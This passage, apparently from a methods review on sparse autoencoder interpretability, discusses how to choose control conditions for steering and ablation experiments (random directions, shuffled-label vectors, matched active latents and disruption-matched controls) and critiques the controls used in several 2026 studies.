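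Recent ablation studies tend to choose live latents as controls. McKenzie and colleagues studied how Llama-3.3-70B sometimes corrects itself after steering has taken it off topic. Ablating 26 latents associated with this behavior reduced the rate of successful self-correction from 3.8% to 2.8%. Ablating random latents with similar firing rates and activation sizes gave a rate of 4.2%, which was within the margin of error of the original 3.8%. Ablating dead latents would also have left the rate near 3.8%, but that result was certain in advance, whereas ablating the random live latents could have reduced it.

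*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) draws its random comparison sets only from active latents. A later study of GraphCast, *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models* (2026), uses random directions and live latents with similar firing rates. Some selection rules exclude dead latents automatically. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* leaves out any latent whose ablation has almost no effect on the output, and *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* discards latents whose activation never varies.

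An SAE may also have too few dead latents to choose from. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) reports that 0.269% of latents (about 11 out of 4,096) were dead in one of its SAEs and none were dead in two others. *One-Step is Enough* found no dead latents in any of its SAEs.

### What to check before using one

The latent must not activate on the test prompts or on any text the model generates, regardless of how it was labeled in the original training run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives an activation rate below 0.01% as one possible threshold for "dead", but says the threshold should depend on the setting. A latent just under that rate could easily activate during an experiment.

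The length of the decoder vector matters for steering, and only some SAEs fix it at one. If the tested latent's vector has length 1 and the dead latent's has length 0.1, the same α moves the activation only a tenth as far along the dead direction, and the control will look harmless for that reason alone. Rescaling both vectors to length one fixes this.

The dead direction should also not resemble a live one. The researcher can check this by computing its cosine similarity with every live decoder direction. Large negative values matter as well as large positive ones, because a negative multiple of the dead direction could have the effect under test. Some similarity is normal, since even if all the directions were random, one with 768 entries would have a similarity of about 0.14 in absolute value to the closest of 8,192 live directions. A dead latent with a similarity of 0.6 to the latent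 under test is a poor control for it.

Low similarity does not show that the direction is meaningless, especially in an SAE trained with AuxK. A further check is to measure how much the activations vary along the dead direction. For a random direction in d dimensions, the expected variance is the total variance divided by d, so a much higher value suggests that training or initialization has aligned the latent with something the model uses. Another check is to steer with several dead latents and with random directions of the same length. If the dead latents produce recognizable topics and the random directions don't, the dead latents are unsuitable as negative controls.

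## Random directions as controls in steering

Training may have shaped a dead latent's direction. A random vector avoids this problem because the researcher generates it independently of the model. It also works as a control for any steering vector, including one that doesn't come from an SAE.

### The procedure

Suppose the tested intervention adds αd to the activations at some layer, where d has length one and α is positive. The random control then takes four steps:

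1. Draw a vector g with as many entries as the activation vector, each from a standard normal distribution.
2. Rescale it to the length of the tested push, which gives v = αg/‖g‖.
3. Add v at the same layer and token positions, on the same prompts, and score the outputs in the same way.
4. Repeat with new draws of g, and compare the tested effect with the whole spread of control effects.

Drawing the entries of g from a normal distribution makes every direction equally likely, because the probability density of g depends only on its length. Entries drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 would favor directions toward the corners of a cube. Step 2 matches the random vector's length to that of the vector actually added to the activations, so if a study multiplies each latent's direction by the latent's peak activation, it must multiply the random vector by the same factor.

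Running the model without steering is also useful, because otherwise the researcher can't tell whether the random vectors do nothing or have a sizeable effect.

### Why a random vector is a weak rival

In a model with 4,096-entry activations, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen in advance. The squared cosines between a vector and 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions add up to 1. A random vector favors none of these directions, so each squared cosine averages 1/4,096, and the typical cosine is the square root of that, 1/64 or about 0.016. Adding a random vector of length 10 therefore moves the activation only about 0.16 along the "French" direction.

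Drawing more random vectors is unlikely to produce one close to the tested direction. The closest of 50 typically has a cosine of about 0.04 with it, and the chance that a single draw reaches 0.1 in absolute value is about one in six billion.

A random vector is a good control in one respect, because it is nearly perpendicular to the direction under test and so contains almost none of it. But it is also nearly perpendicular to every other particular direction that the model uses. Suppose the activation space has 4,096 dimensions and the later layers respond strongly to only 100 of them. A random vector's component in those 100 dimensions has about 16% of the vector's length (2.4% of its squared length), while a learned vector could lie entirely within them. The learned vector could then have a larger effect than every random one, regardless of what it represents.

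Researchers can make the control harder to beat by choosing a more meaningful direction, or by matching something other than length:

| Control | Rival explanation it can exclude |
|---|---|
| Random vector of the same length | Any push of this length has the effect |
| Decoder direction of a random live latent | Any direction in the dictionary has the effect |
| Vector from the same examples with shuffled labels | Any vector computed from these examples has the effect |
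| Vector for an unrelated concept or task | Any vector that represents something has the effect |
| Any of these, rescaled to cause equal disruption | Any equally disruptive push has the effect |

### What random directions do to the output

Random directions often change a model's output noticeably. *Many Are My Names* looked for latents that distinguish the ordinary Assistant from roleplay characters and story narration in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google chat model. It steered with each candidate latent at plus and minus twice its peak activation, using four Assistant prompts, four roleplay prompts and four story prompts, with three samples per prompt. Each combination of prompt type and steering direction formed a group of 12 outputs, for six groups in total. A language-model judge described the latent's effect and marked the outputs that showed it. A latent passed if, in at least two groups,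 at least 10 of the 12 outputs showed the effect.

The control used 50 random directions at each of three layers, with lengths sampled from the real latents' peak activations, and put them through the same test. Everything that passed was then sorted by type of effect. "Indistinct" means the effect was weak or not consistent across at least four of the six groups.

| | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
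|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions that passed, out of 50 | 36 | 30 | 20 |
| Indistinct, among random directions that passed | 69% | 77% | 85% |
| Indistinct, among latents that passed | 26% | 26% | 21% |

More than half of the random directions also changed the output visibly and repeatedly, so passing this test is weak evidence that a latent is special. The real latents differed from the random directions mainly in the kind of change they produced. The percentages for random directions cover only those that passed, so about 11, 7 and 3 of the original 50 had a recognizable effect, such as a melancholic tone or a theme of burdens.

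Of the 529 real latents, 15 made a character talk like the Assistant, but none of the random directions did. At the latents' rates, one would expect three or four such cases among the 86 random directions that passed. Finding none is suggestive, but it doesn't show that random directions can't have this effect.

The comparison also gives the real latents an advantage unrelated to SAEs, because they were filtered before the steering test and the random directions were not. The paper kept only latents that fired on a large share of the samples and distinguished between the kinds of prompt, and it discarded many that depended on the exact wording. The result is good evidence that carefully selected latents have more coherent effects than random directions, but latents picked at random from the same SAE might do much worse.

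How strongly a direction disturbs the model does not determine what it makes the model do. Suppose SAE directions must be about as long as random ones before the output changes noticeably. This would not conflict with the persona result, because a latent and a random vector of the same length could change the output by the same total amount, even if the latent makes every character more formal while the random vector changes each story in a different way. Conversely, a latent that disturbs the model more than random vectors do need not have a consistent meaning.

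### Random latents

Comparing a latent with other live latents from the same SAE removes the advantage of having a learned direction.

*Many Are My Names* used 40 random latents in a second experiment. Some of the paper's latents made the text more literary, and steering against them made the model sound like the Assistant again. To measure this in the activations, the paper subtracted the model's average activation when answering as the Assistant from its average when playing a character, and used the difference as an axis. It then steered with each latent in both directions and measured how far the activations at later layers moved along this axis.

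Steering with a latent whose direction points along the axis will move the activations along it, even if the model does not respond to the change. To remove this contribution, the paper fitted a straight line predicting each random latent's movement from its cosine similarity with the axis, then counted only the tested latent's movement beyond that prediction. All the vectors had the same length, so this control accounts for both length and alignment with the axis. It also uses only learned directions.

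The tested latents moved the activations between 1.0 and 3.7 standard deviations further than predicted, measured at the layer where each latent had its largest effect. The standard deviation here is that of the random latents around their predicted values. The upper end of this range is strong evidence of a specific effect, but the lower end is not, because about one in six random latents would exceed 1.0 in the same direction if their movements are normally distributed. Choosing the best layer for each latent further weakens the evidence from a value of 1.0.

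The paper also reports p-values below one in a million at most layers. These come from comparing the 40 prompts with one another, so they show that a latent's effect is consistent from prompt to prompt. Specificity requires that the effect be rare among latents, which these p-values don't test. An ordinary latent with a small effect could also have a low p-value if the effect were the same on every prompt.

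### Vectors from shuffled labels

Many steering vectors come from labeled examples instead of an SAE. In contrastive activation addition, a researcher collects N pairs of answers to the same questions, one showing a behavior such as flattery and one not, and averages the differences between their activations:

v = (1/N) Σ δᵢ, where δᵢ = hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻

The vector could have an effect because it represents the behavior, or because the examples share a topic or style and any vector computed from them would do. Shuffling the labels tests for this. The researcher flips a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap its two answers, so that the control vector is

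u = (1/N) Σ εᵢδᵢ

with each εᵢ equal to +1 or −1 at random. The control uses the same examples and the same procedure, but the labels no longer mean anything. The last step is to rescale u to the length of v.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, ran this test on four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviors, including flattery, refusal and hallucination. Each question had two possible answers, and the outcome was the probability the model gave to the one showing the behavior. Raj used validation data to choose the layer and strength for each behavior, with limits on how much steering could reduce accuracy on three standard benchmarks. Raj then tested the resulting 109 settings on new questions, with 20 control vectors of each type per setting.

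The learned vectors moved the probability in the intended direction by 12.4 percentage points on average. Shuffled vectors and random vectors of the same length both averaged about 0.1 points, so by this measure they look equally easy to beat as controls.

The averages are misleading, though, because a control vector is as likely to push towards the behavior as away from it, so the effects cancel out. Raj also compared each learned vector with the 97.5th percentile of its 20 controls. The learned vector exceeded that level in 96% of settings when the controls were random vectors, but in only 72% when they were shuffled vectors. On Llama 3.1, the figure for shuffled vectors was 53%. In the other 15 of the model's 32 settings, at least one of the 20 shuffled vectors did as well as the learned one. Raj treats these percentages as descriptive because 20 draws give only a rough estimate of the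 97.5th percentile.

The geometry probably explains why shuffled vectors are harder to beat. Write eᵢ for the difference between δᵢ and the average v, and ε̄ for the average of the random signs. Then

u = ε̄v + (1/N) Σ εᵢeᵢ

The first term is a multiple of the real vector. Both terms shrink at the same rate as N grows, so rescaling u to full length restores both. If the individual differences depart from v by about three times the length of v, a cosine similarity between u and v with a magnitude of 0.3, positive or negative, is quite normal. That magnitude is about 20 times the typical value for a random vector.

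A shuffled vector can therefore have a substantial component along v, the direction it is supposed to be a control for. If a shuffled vector works as well as v, this could be because any vector from these examples would work, or because this one happens to point partly along v. Raj's results do not distinguish between these explanations. A researcher could test them by checking whether the shuffled vectors with the largest effects are also the most similar to v, or by removing the component along v from each shuffled vector before rescaling it.

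The learned vectors also had an advantage over every type of control, because Raj chose the layer and strength to suit the learned vector and used the same ones for the controls. Testing on new questions prevents the learned vector from benefiting from chance features of the validation questions, but a control might still have done better at a layer and strength chosen for it.

### Vectors for other concepts and tasks

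Vectors for other concepts are often the most informative controls, because they represent something the model uses. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) show how much difference these controls can make in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They studied function vectors, which average the outputs of a few attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. They tested one task per model, turning present-tense verbs into the past tense on Qwen2.5-7B and translating English into Spanish on Llama-3.1-8B.

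Each prompt contained ten demonstrations and a query. Shih and colleagues shuffled the answers among the demonstrations, so that "dog" might appear next to the Spanish word for "cat". They then tested whether adding the function vector made the model favor the correct answer. For reference, they replaced the activation at the final token with the one from the unshuffled prompt, at the chosen layer and every later one. A score of 1 means the vector had the same effect as this replacement, and 0 means it had no effect.

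| Vector (all the same length within each model) | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector for the task | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Function vector for a different task | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| Change between shuffled and correct prompts, averaged over other prompts | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Change between shuffled and correct versions of the same prompt | 0.61 | −0.10 |
| Random vector | 0.18 | −0.32 |

On Qwen, the function vector had three times the effect of the random vector, but the function vector for a different task did about as well (the gap between 0.67 and 0.54 is well within the margin of error). The effect therefore depends on the direction, but not on the direction being the one for this task. With the random vector as the only control, the function vector would have looked fairly specific to the task. On Llama, the function vector beat every control by a wide margin, and its effect seems to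 be specific to the task.

The two vectors that scored 0.61 on Qwen come from the task itself, so we would expect them to help with it, and their scores are not evidence against specificity. Only the function vector for a different task is an unrelated control, and each model had only one.

Shih and colleagues do not identify what the function vectors do on Qwen. Perhaps any function vector makes the model rely less on the shuffled demonstrations and more on what it learned in training about the query word. This would favor the correct answer whichever task the vector came from.

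The pushes in this experiment were also very large. The function vector was 77 times as long as the typical change between the shuffled and correct prompts on Qwen, and 26 times as long on Llama. When Shih and colleagues shortened it to the length of that change, its effect fell to 0.007 on Qwen and 0.017 on Llama. Controls matched to the original vector's length are just as far outside the model's normal range, so the comparison only shows which directions matter for very large pushes. The model may not use any of these directions in the same way during normal operation.

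An outcome that is hard to produce by chance can make up for a weak control. In another experiment, Shih and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model to track a state through a sequence of moves, writing down the new state after each move. They then edited the activation at one of these states so that it encoded a different state, and checked whether the model applied the next move to the edited state. It did so 80% of the time with one set of rules and 91% with another, compared with about 2% for edits in random directions. Random damage is unlikely to produce the exact state that follows from the edit. When the next move was different, the model's answer changed to match, which is hard to explain if the edit merely favored a particular answer.

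The random edits in that experiment had the same number of dimensions as the real one, 16 out of 3,584, but were not necessarily the same size. Projecting a change onto 16 random dimensions keeps only about 7% of its length. Researchers using this kind of control should rescale it, or also test the part of the change that lies outside the chosen 16 dimensions. Shih and colleagues tested that part, and it also scored about 2%.

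Truly unrelated concepts can be hard to find. Raj found that picking a vector with a low cosine similarity to the tested one is unreliable. Raj steered with the vector for each of the seven behaviors and measured the effect on each of the others, at seven depths in each of the four models. Vectors with a positive cosine similarity tended to push each other's behaviors in the same direction, with a modest rank correlation of 0.29. But the absolute size of the cosine similarity barely predicted the size of the effect, with a correlation of 0.04. A vector nearly perpendicular to the tested one can still have a large effect on the same behavior, so researchers have to choose unrelated concepts by their meaning and use several of them.

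### When the random vector has an effect of its own

A random control can change the outcome. In the Llama experiment above, the random vector moved the model away from the correct answer by about a third of the reference effect. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, a study of how models write stories. They trained a probe to predict whether the next event in a story would change the relationships between characters, and turned its weights into a steering direction. They then steered OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, throughout the writing of 100 stories in each condition. Another language model counted the events.

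Without steering, about 40% of the events in a story were social. At the two highest strengths, steering changed this share by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Strength | Towards social events | Away from social events | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | +17.1 | −24.4 | −6.6 |
| 32 | +26.1 | −32.7 | −7.8 |

The random direction was perpendicular to the probe direction, and its effect was statistically distinguishable from zero at both strengths. It reproduced about a quarter of the effect of steering away from social events. The probe direction had a much larger effect, and it worked for steering both toward and away from social events.

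The size of the specific effect depends on the baseline. At strength 16, steering towards social events added 17.1 points compared with no steering, but 23.7 points compared with the random direction. Steering away removed 24.4 points compared with no steering, but only 17.8 compared with the random direction. The random direction is the better baseline if any push of this length makes stories less social, but not if this particular random vector happened to have that effect. Jung and colleagues used a single random direction throughout, which they describe as a limited control, and one direction isn't enough to tell which is the case.

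Steering in the opposite direction provides another control that costs very little. For small pushes, the effect of a direction reverses when the push does. Damage from pushing the activations too far is more likely to have the same sign either way. With Δ₊ and Δ₋ for the changes caused by steering forwards and backwards, the two parts are

directional part = (Δ₊ − Δ₋)/2

shared part = (Δ₊ + Δ₋)/2

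For the story experiment, the directional part is 20.7 points at strength 16 and 29.4 at strength 32, while the shared part is −3.6 and −3.3. This supports the idea that a strong push in any direction makes stories slightly less social, though by less than the result from the one random vector suggested. The separation is only approximate, partly because the share of social events can't fall below zero, which limits the effect of steering away but not of steering towards.

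The same calculation can also show that an effect doesn't depend on the direction of steering. Raj had the steered models write free-form answers to 24 prompts per behavior, which a language model scored from 0 to 4. For hallucination, the average score was 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 with steering either towards or away from hallucination. The directional part is close to zero, so the steering probably just made the answers worse. On multiple-choice questions, the learned vectors had clearly beaten the random controls on average. Beating random controls on one outcome is therefore little evidence about another, even with the same model and vectors.

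### Matching the disruption instead of the length

Steering vectors of the same length can damage a model's output to very different degrees. In a pilot experiment, Jung and colleagues tried the same method on a Gemma model. At strength 16, all 30 stories were incoherent when they steered towards social events, and so were all 30 when they steered away. The random direction, with the same length, produced no incoherent stories. The share of social events fell from about 24% to zero whether they steered towards or away from them, because the stories no longer contained any events.

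If a researcher had steered only away from social events and measured only their share, the share would have dropped sharply, as intended, and a random vector of the same length would have seemed harmless by comparison. The direction would have seemed to affect social events specifically, when steering with it had only broken the model. To avoid this kind of error, some researchers match the control to the steering vector by downstream effects instead of length.

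In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal computations of eight open models and asked the models whether anything had changed. A model might answer yes because it has some access to the altered part, or because the intervention disrupted its processing as any damage would. A random vector of the same length cannot separate these explanations if it does less damage than the intervention. Ferrara therefore proposes impact matching, which uses random perturbations that disrupt the model's later processing as much as the intervention does.

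Impact matching succeeded for one of the eight models and overshot for another. The other six received random vectors of length one instead. This mattered little for the main result, because no model could tell a real intervention from a sham one in which nothing had changed, so there was no successful detection to check against the control.

Raj matched the disruption more consistently, using a method from *SteerCheck*, a 2026 paper by Luo and colleagues. It measures disruption by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities without steering, p₀, and with it, p:

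KL(p₀‖p) = Σ p₀(t) log(p₀(t)/p(t)), summed over all possible next tokens t

The divergence is zero if steering leaves the probabilities unchanged, and it grows as the steered and unsteered probabilities differ more. Raj computed the average divergence caused by the learned vector on 48 prompts, then adjusted the length of each random direction until its average divergence was within 10% of that value. This worked for 94.7% of the random directions overall, but for only 82% on Mistral, one of the four models.

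The matched random vectors moved the target behavior by only about 0.3 percentage points on average, compared with 12.4 for the learned vectors. The learned vector exceeded the 97.5th percentile of these controls in 84% of settings, compared with 96% for random vectors of the same length and 72% for shuffled vectors. The matched control was therefore less strict than shuffling, although Raj presents it as the strictest of the three. This is probably because its directions are still random and rarely align with anything the model uses, however disruptive the push is. A stricter test would use shuffled vectors or vectors for other concepts, matched for disruption.

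Matching on downstream effects also has a drawback, because those effects may include the one the researcher wants to measure. Suppose steering with a "falsehood" latent lowers a model's accuracy on factual questions by 20 points by making it state falsehoods confidently. The researcher then lengthens a random vector until it changes the model's answers to the same questions by the same amount. The random vector probably does this only by garbling the answers, which might lower accuracy by 15 points. Subtracting the control leaves 5 points, so the latent appears to have almost no specific effect, although it may have caused the entire 20-point drop by making the model say false things.

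General damage to the model is less of a concern when the outcome is something that damage rarely produces, such as fluent French. For outcomes such as accuracy, a researcher can report comparisons with random vectors of equal length and with random vectors that disrupt the model equally. If the tested direction has a larger effect than both, neither length nor general damage can explain the difference. If it has a larger effect than only the equal-length vectors, the result is ambiguous, and reading the outputs may be the only way to tell garbled answers from false ones.

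Raj's solution was to match the disruption on prompts unrelated to the target behavior. The 48 prompts came from the other six behaviors, eight from each, so the controls for flattery had to disrupt the model as much as the flattery vector did on questions about topics such as refusal and hallucination. This leaves most of the target effect out of the matching. The method works less well if the behaviors overlap. A vector that makes a model more flattering may also make it refuse less often, and the calibration would count that change as general disruption even though it is part of the vector's effect. The random vectors would then be too long, which makes the control stricter than intended.

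## Active latents as matched controls in ablation

Ablation removes something the model may be using, so a fair control removes something else that is active at the same point. Latents drawn at random from the whole dictionary are rarely active there. An arbitrary vector can serve as a control for steering because steering adds something to the activations.

Take an SAE with 16,384 latents, 64 of which are active at each token. A randomly drawn latent has a 64/16,384 chance of being active at a given token, or about 0.4%. For ten of them, the chance that none is active is

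(1 − 64/16,384)¹⁰ ≈ 0.96

So about 96% of the time, ablating all ten at that token changes nothing, just as if they were dead.

The random set contains 0.04 active latents on average. If removing each active latent did the same damage, removing ten would do 256 times as much damage as this control. A researcher drawing latents at random would have to ablate about 2,560 to remove ten active ones.

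The 96% figure assumes that all latents fire equally often and independently of each other. Real firing rates are uneven, which makes individual control sets unpredictable. Suppose 32 latents fire on every token and the rest share the other 32 active slots. About 98% of random sets of ten contain none of the 32 constant latents and are silent on about 98% of tokens. The other 2% of sets are never silent. The average is still 96%, but a researcher who draws a single set will usually get one that is active on fewer tokens than the 96% figure implies.

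### Matching step by step

A matched control avoids this problem by starting from latents that are active where the ablation happens. The researcher then narrows the candidates down:

1. **Activity at the same positions.** Keep only latents that fire at the tokens where the tested latent will be ablated. Two latents rarely fire on exactly the same tokens, so in practice this means setting a minimum overlap.
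2. **Firing rate.** Among these, prefer latents that fire about as often as the tested one on ordinary text. A latent that fires on half of all tokens probably does a more general job than one that fires on one token in a thousand.
3. **Activation size.** Compare the latents' activations on the tokens where they fire, not their averages over all tokens.
4. **Decoder norm.** Ablation moves the activation by a distance of zᵢ‖dᵢ‖. A latent with an activation of 4 and a decoder vector of length 0.5 therefore makes the same size of edit as one with an activation of 2 and a decoder vector of length 1. If the SAE doesn't fix the decoder vectors at length one, the product is the quantity to match.
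5. **Number of latents removed.** If the test ablates nine latents together, each control should also ablate nine.

Matching the latents one by one doesn't guarantee that the combined edits have the same size. For a set of latents, the squared length of the combined edit is

‖Σ zᵢdᵢ‖² = Σ zᵢ²‖dᵢ‖² + 2 Σ zᵢzⱼ(dᵢ · dⱼ), with the last sum over all pairs

When nine latents each make an edit of length 1, the combined edit has length 3 if their directions are perpendicular and 4.8 if each pair has a cosine similarity of 0.2. Latents chosen because they respond to the same concept may well point in similar directions, so a researcher should also compare the lengths of the combined edits.

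### A matching score and what it leaves out

Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, turned part of this procedure into a formula. They studied physics-informed neural networks, which learn to solve a differential equation, such as the one for the flow of heat. These networks take a position and a time and output the solution at that point. Patil and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 latents on the last hidden layer and looked for the latent whose activation best tracked each of several physical quantities, such as the steepness of the solution. For each of these latents k*, they chose as controls the ten other latents with the lowest values of

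score(k) = |z̄ₖ − z̄ₖ*| + |‖dₖ‖ − ‖dₖ*‖|

where z̄ₖ is latent k's average activation over all points. Suppose the tested latent has an average activation of 0.20. A candidate with an average of 0.21 and a decoder vector of the same length scores 0.01, and one with an average of 0.26 scores 0.06, so the first is the better match. All the decoder vectors in these SAEs have length one, so the second term is always zero and the score matches only the average activation.

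An average over all points combines how often a latent fires with how strongly it fires. A latent that fires at 10 on 1% of points has the same average as one that fires at 0.1 everywhere, so the two score as a perfect match.

This matters because of what Patil and colleagues measured. They ablated each latent and found the smallest share of all points that contained 80% of the change in the network's output. A small share means that the effect is concentrated in one region, as one would expect from a latent for a shock wave. But the output is a linear function of the last hidden layer, so ablating latent k changes it by

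Δu = zₖ(W · dₖ)

where W holds the output weights. The factor in brackets is the same at every point, so the effect is concentrated exactly where the latent's activation is. The experiment therefore compares how concentrated the latents' firing patterns are, a trait that the matching score leaves free to vary.

The results are also hard to interpret. Patil and colleagues subtract the controls' share from the tested latent's share, so a negative number means the tested latent had the more concentrated effect. The difference was slightly negative for two of the six equations (−0.025 and −0.013) and positive for the other four (from 0.005 to 0.125), so the controls had the more concentrated effect on most of the equations. But the paper describes the positive values as an advantage for the tested latents. Unless the signs in its results table are reversed, the comparison with the controls is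 evidence against the paper's claim.

Silent controls would have been less of a problem in these SAEs than in a typical language-model SAE, because an average of 77 to 141 of the 512 latents were active at each point. By the earlier formula, ten random latents would all be silent only 4% to 20% of the time.

### Controls that do almost nothing

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, matched controls to latents by activation size when they fire, which avoids the problem with averages. They studied latents that respond to a single word, such as "Manhattan", and its variants, so there is little doubt about what the ablation should affect. They ran 4,096 passages of 128 tokens through each model, ablated each latent where it fired, and measured the change in the model's score for the latent's word.

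Cho and colleagues chose controls from the same SAE that were not single-word latents and whose average activation when active was within a factor of two of the tested latent's. They measured the controls' effect at the same positions and on the same word as the tested latent's. The paper reports five controls per latent, but its totals work out to three for one set of SAEs.

On Google's Gemma-2-2B, this gave 2,626 pairs for Google's GemmaScope SAEs and 4,574 for a set of BatchTopK SAEs. The single-word latents did more damage than the controls, with a rank-biserial correlation between 0.56 and 0.70. To compute this correlation, one ranks the pairs by the size of the difference in damage between the single-word latent and its control, adds up the ranks of the pairs in which the single-word latent did more damage, subtracts the ranks of the other pairs, and divides by the sum of all ranks.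 The pairs in which the single-word latent did more damage account for 78% of that sum at a correlation of 0.56 and 85% at 0.70.

Cho and colleagues also split the latents into four groups by activation size to check whether the result came from a few very active ones. The correlation was 0.27–0.43 in the group with the smallest activations and 0.69–0.83 in the group with the largest, so the effect is larger for strongly active latents but not limited to them.

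Ablating the control latents had almost no effect. In both sets of SAEs, the median change in the word's score was −0.00006 for the controls, compared with −0.0024 and −0.0050 for the tested latents. On two other models, the median for the controls was zero to five decimal places.

One explanation is that the controls were active but had nothing to do with the word, which would be good evidence that the tested latents are specific. The other is that most of the controls were silent at the positions where Cho and colleagues measured their effect. The matching rule, as described, covers how strongly a control fires when it is active, but not whether it fires at the tested positions. The GemmaScope SAEs have 16,384 latents, as in the example at the start of this section, so a control chosen without regard to position would usually be silent there. Reporting how often the controls fired at the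 tested positions would distinguish the two explanations, but splitting the latents by activation size doesn't, because a silent control has no effect in any of the four groups.

Inert controls also weaken another of the paper's arguments. After ablating a latent, Cho and colleagues ranked all words by score and counted the latent's word as keeping its place if its rank number no more than doubled. The word kept its place for 96–98% of latents in LlamaScope, a set of SAEs for Llama models, but for only 62–71% in the GemmaScope SAEs for Gemma 2. They argue that the ablation method did not cause this gap, because the controls didn't differ between the two sets. But the word kept its place for at least 99.96% of the controls in every set, which left almost no room for a difference to appear.

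### Controls that do some damage

The controls in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* clearly had an effect. The study looked for latents that help Gemma-2-2B learn a task from its prompt. It used three types of SAE with about 65,000 latents each and four tasks: copying a sequence of random words, giving a list of words the label that the prompt assigns to it, completing rules about invented words, and translating single words. For each task, the study selected the latents that were active at the last token of at least 90% of the prompts and in nearly all the variants of the task. This left 4 to 78 latents per task and SAE.

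Nine latents chosen at random would have been an extreme case of the silent-control problem. The selected latents were each active on at least 90% of prompts, so on average at least eight of a set of nine were active. Even if 100 latents were active at the last token, nine chosen at random from 65,000 would include an average of only 0.014 active latents. For each comparison, the paper instead drew 20 control sets of the same size as the tested set, with similar firing frequency and average strength.

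The tests used only prompts that the model normally answers correctly, so accuracy without ablation was 100%. Each cell shows the accuracy after ablating the selected latents, followed by the average for the control sets:

| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a sequence | 95.7% / 98.3% | 65.1% / 95.7% | 64.3% / 95.8% |
| Labelling word lists | 76.5% / 93.4% | 18.4% / 93.6% | 19.9% / 94.7% |
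| Completing invented rules | 71.3% / 94.4% | 47.1% / 95.7% | 17.9% / 92.1% |
| Translating words | 89.9% / 98.7% | 72.9% / 98.2% | 66.0% / 97.5% |

Ablating the selected latents reduced accuracy more than ablating the controls in all 12 combinations. In the TopK SAE, ablating nine selected latents reduced accuracy on the labelling task from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating nine matched latents reduced it to 93.6%. The controls lowered accuracy by between 1.3 and 7.9 points, so at least some of them must have been active. Some loss is also expected from any perturbation when accuracy starts at 100%, since it can only fall. For copying in the ReLU SAE, the controls account for 1.7 of the 4.3 points lost, so without this comparison the selected latents would have seemed more important than they are.

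The matching was probably not exact, because the paper selected every latent that met its thresholds, which left only latents that failed at least one of them as controls. If the paper measured firing frequency on the same prompts, many of the controls must have fired less often than the selected latents. This difference is unlikely to explain the drop to 18.4%, but it could explain part of the much smaller gap for copying in the ReLU SAE.

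The controls also don't show that the latents are specific to one task. For the TopK SAE, the paper's selected sets contain five latents for copying and nine for labelling, with a reported overlap of 0.40 (shared latents divided by all latents in either set), so four of the five copying latents are also labelling latents. These may do something that both tasks need, such as finding an earlier part of the prompt, or something as general as preparing to give an answer. Ablating the same latents during an unrelated task could test this.

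### Random active latents without full matching

In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) required their controls to be active but did not match them exactly on firing rate or edit size. They looked for latents that predict when two small Gemma 3 models will get a multiple-choice question wrong. They discarded latents that seemed to depend on the format of the prompt or the letter of the correct answer, and selected 55 of the rest for testing. The controls were random latents that fired on the test questions. They edited each of the selected and control latents on up to ten questions where it was most active.

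The outcome was the model's margin, its score for the correct answer minus its score for the best wrong one. Nourbakhsh and colleagues set each latent to zero, set it to its average, and raised it by three different amounts, then pooled the results, so these figures cover steering as well as ablation:

| Where the edit was made | Average change in margin, tested latents | Average change in margin, random active latents |
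|---|---|---|
| Question and answer options | 0.187 | 0.146 |
| Last token of the prompt | 0.154 | 0.237 |

The changes are absolute values, so they count shifts towards and away from the correct answer alike. In the question and answer options, the random latents had 78% as much effect as the tested ones. The difference was statistically significant, but after Nourbakhsh and colleagues adjusted for the size of the edits and the context, it remained significant only for the answer options. At the last token, the random latents had the larger effect. The filter may be responsible, since it was meant to remove latents tied to answer letters, and the model is about to produce a letter at that point.

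Editing the tested latents also corrected wrong answers more often than editing the controls did, in 0.189% of cases compared with 0.058%. But the same edits that made these 35 corrections also turned 36 correct answers into wrong ones, so the latents influence the model's choice of answer without reliably improving it.

### Keeping the latent and changing the place

Researchers can also use the tested latent as its own control by comparing the damage from ablating it where its concept is present with the damage elsewhere. They then don't need to find a second latent with the same firing rate, activation size and decoder norm.

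*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) used this comparison on Geneformer, a model of gene activity that takes each cell as a list of genes, much as a language model takes text as a list of tokens. Kendiukhov labelled latents by comparing the 20 genes that activated them most with databases of known gene functions. He then ablated 50 well-labelled latents at layer 11, one at a time. For each latent, he divided the change in the model's output at genes that matched the label by the change at all other genes.

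The median ratio was 2.36. The ratio exceeded 2 for 60% of the latents and 10 for 12%. The highest was 114.5, for a latent related to cell differentiation. On average, the change at matching genes was 23 times the change elsewhere. This average is much higher than the median, which suggests that a few latents account for most of the average effect.

A ratio above 1 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the label comes from the genes on which the latent fires most strongly. The SAE has 4,608 latents with 32 active per gene, so the average latent fires on about 14 of the roughly 2,000 genes in a cell. Ablating it leaves the other genes' activations in that layer unchanged and can affect those genes only through later layers, which pass information between genes. The ratio therefore largely compares genes where the latent is active with genes where it is inactive. It could be well above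 1 even if the latent affects only the genes it fires on.

A researcher could improve the test by also ablating the latent where it fires equally strongly but the concept is absent. For example, if a "French" latent sometimes fires on English words borrowed from French, the researcher could compare the damage on those words with the damage on French text.

Another is to measure a matched latent in both places as well. With T for the damage done by the tested latent and M for the damage done by the matched one,

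specific damage = (T at the concept − T elsewhere) − (M at the concept − M elsewhere)

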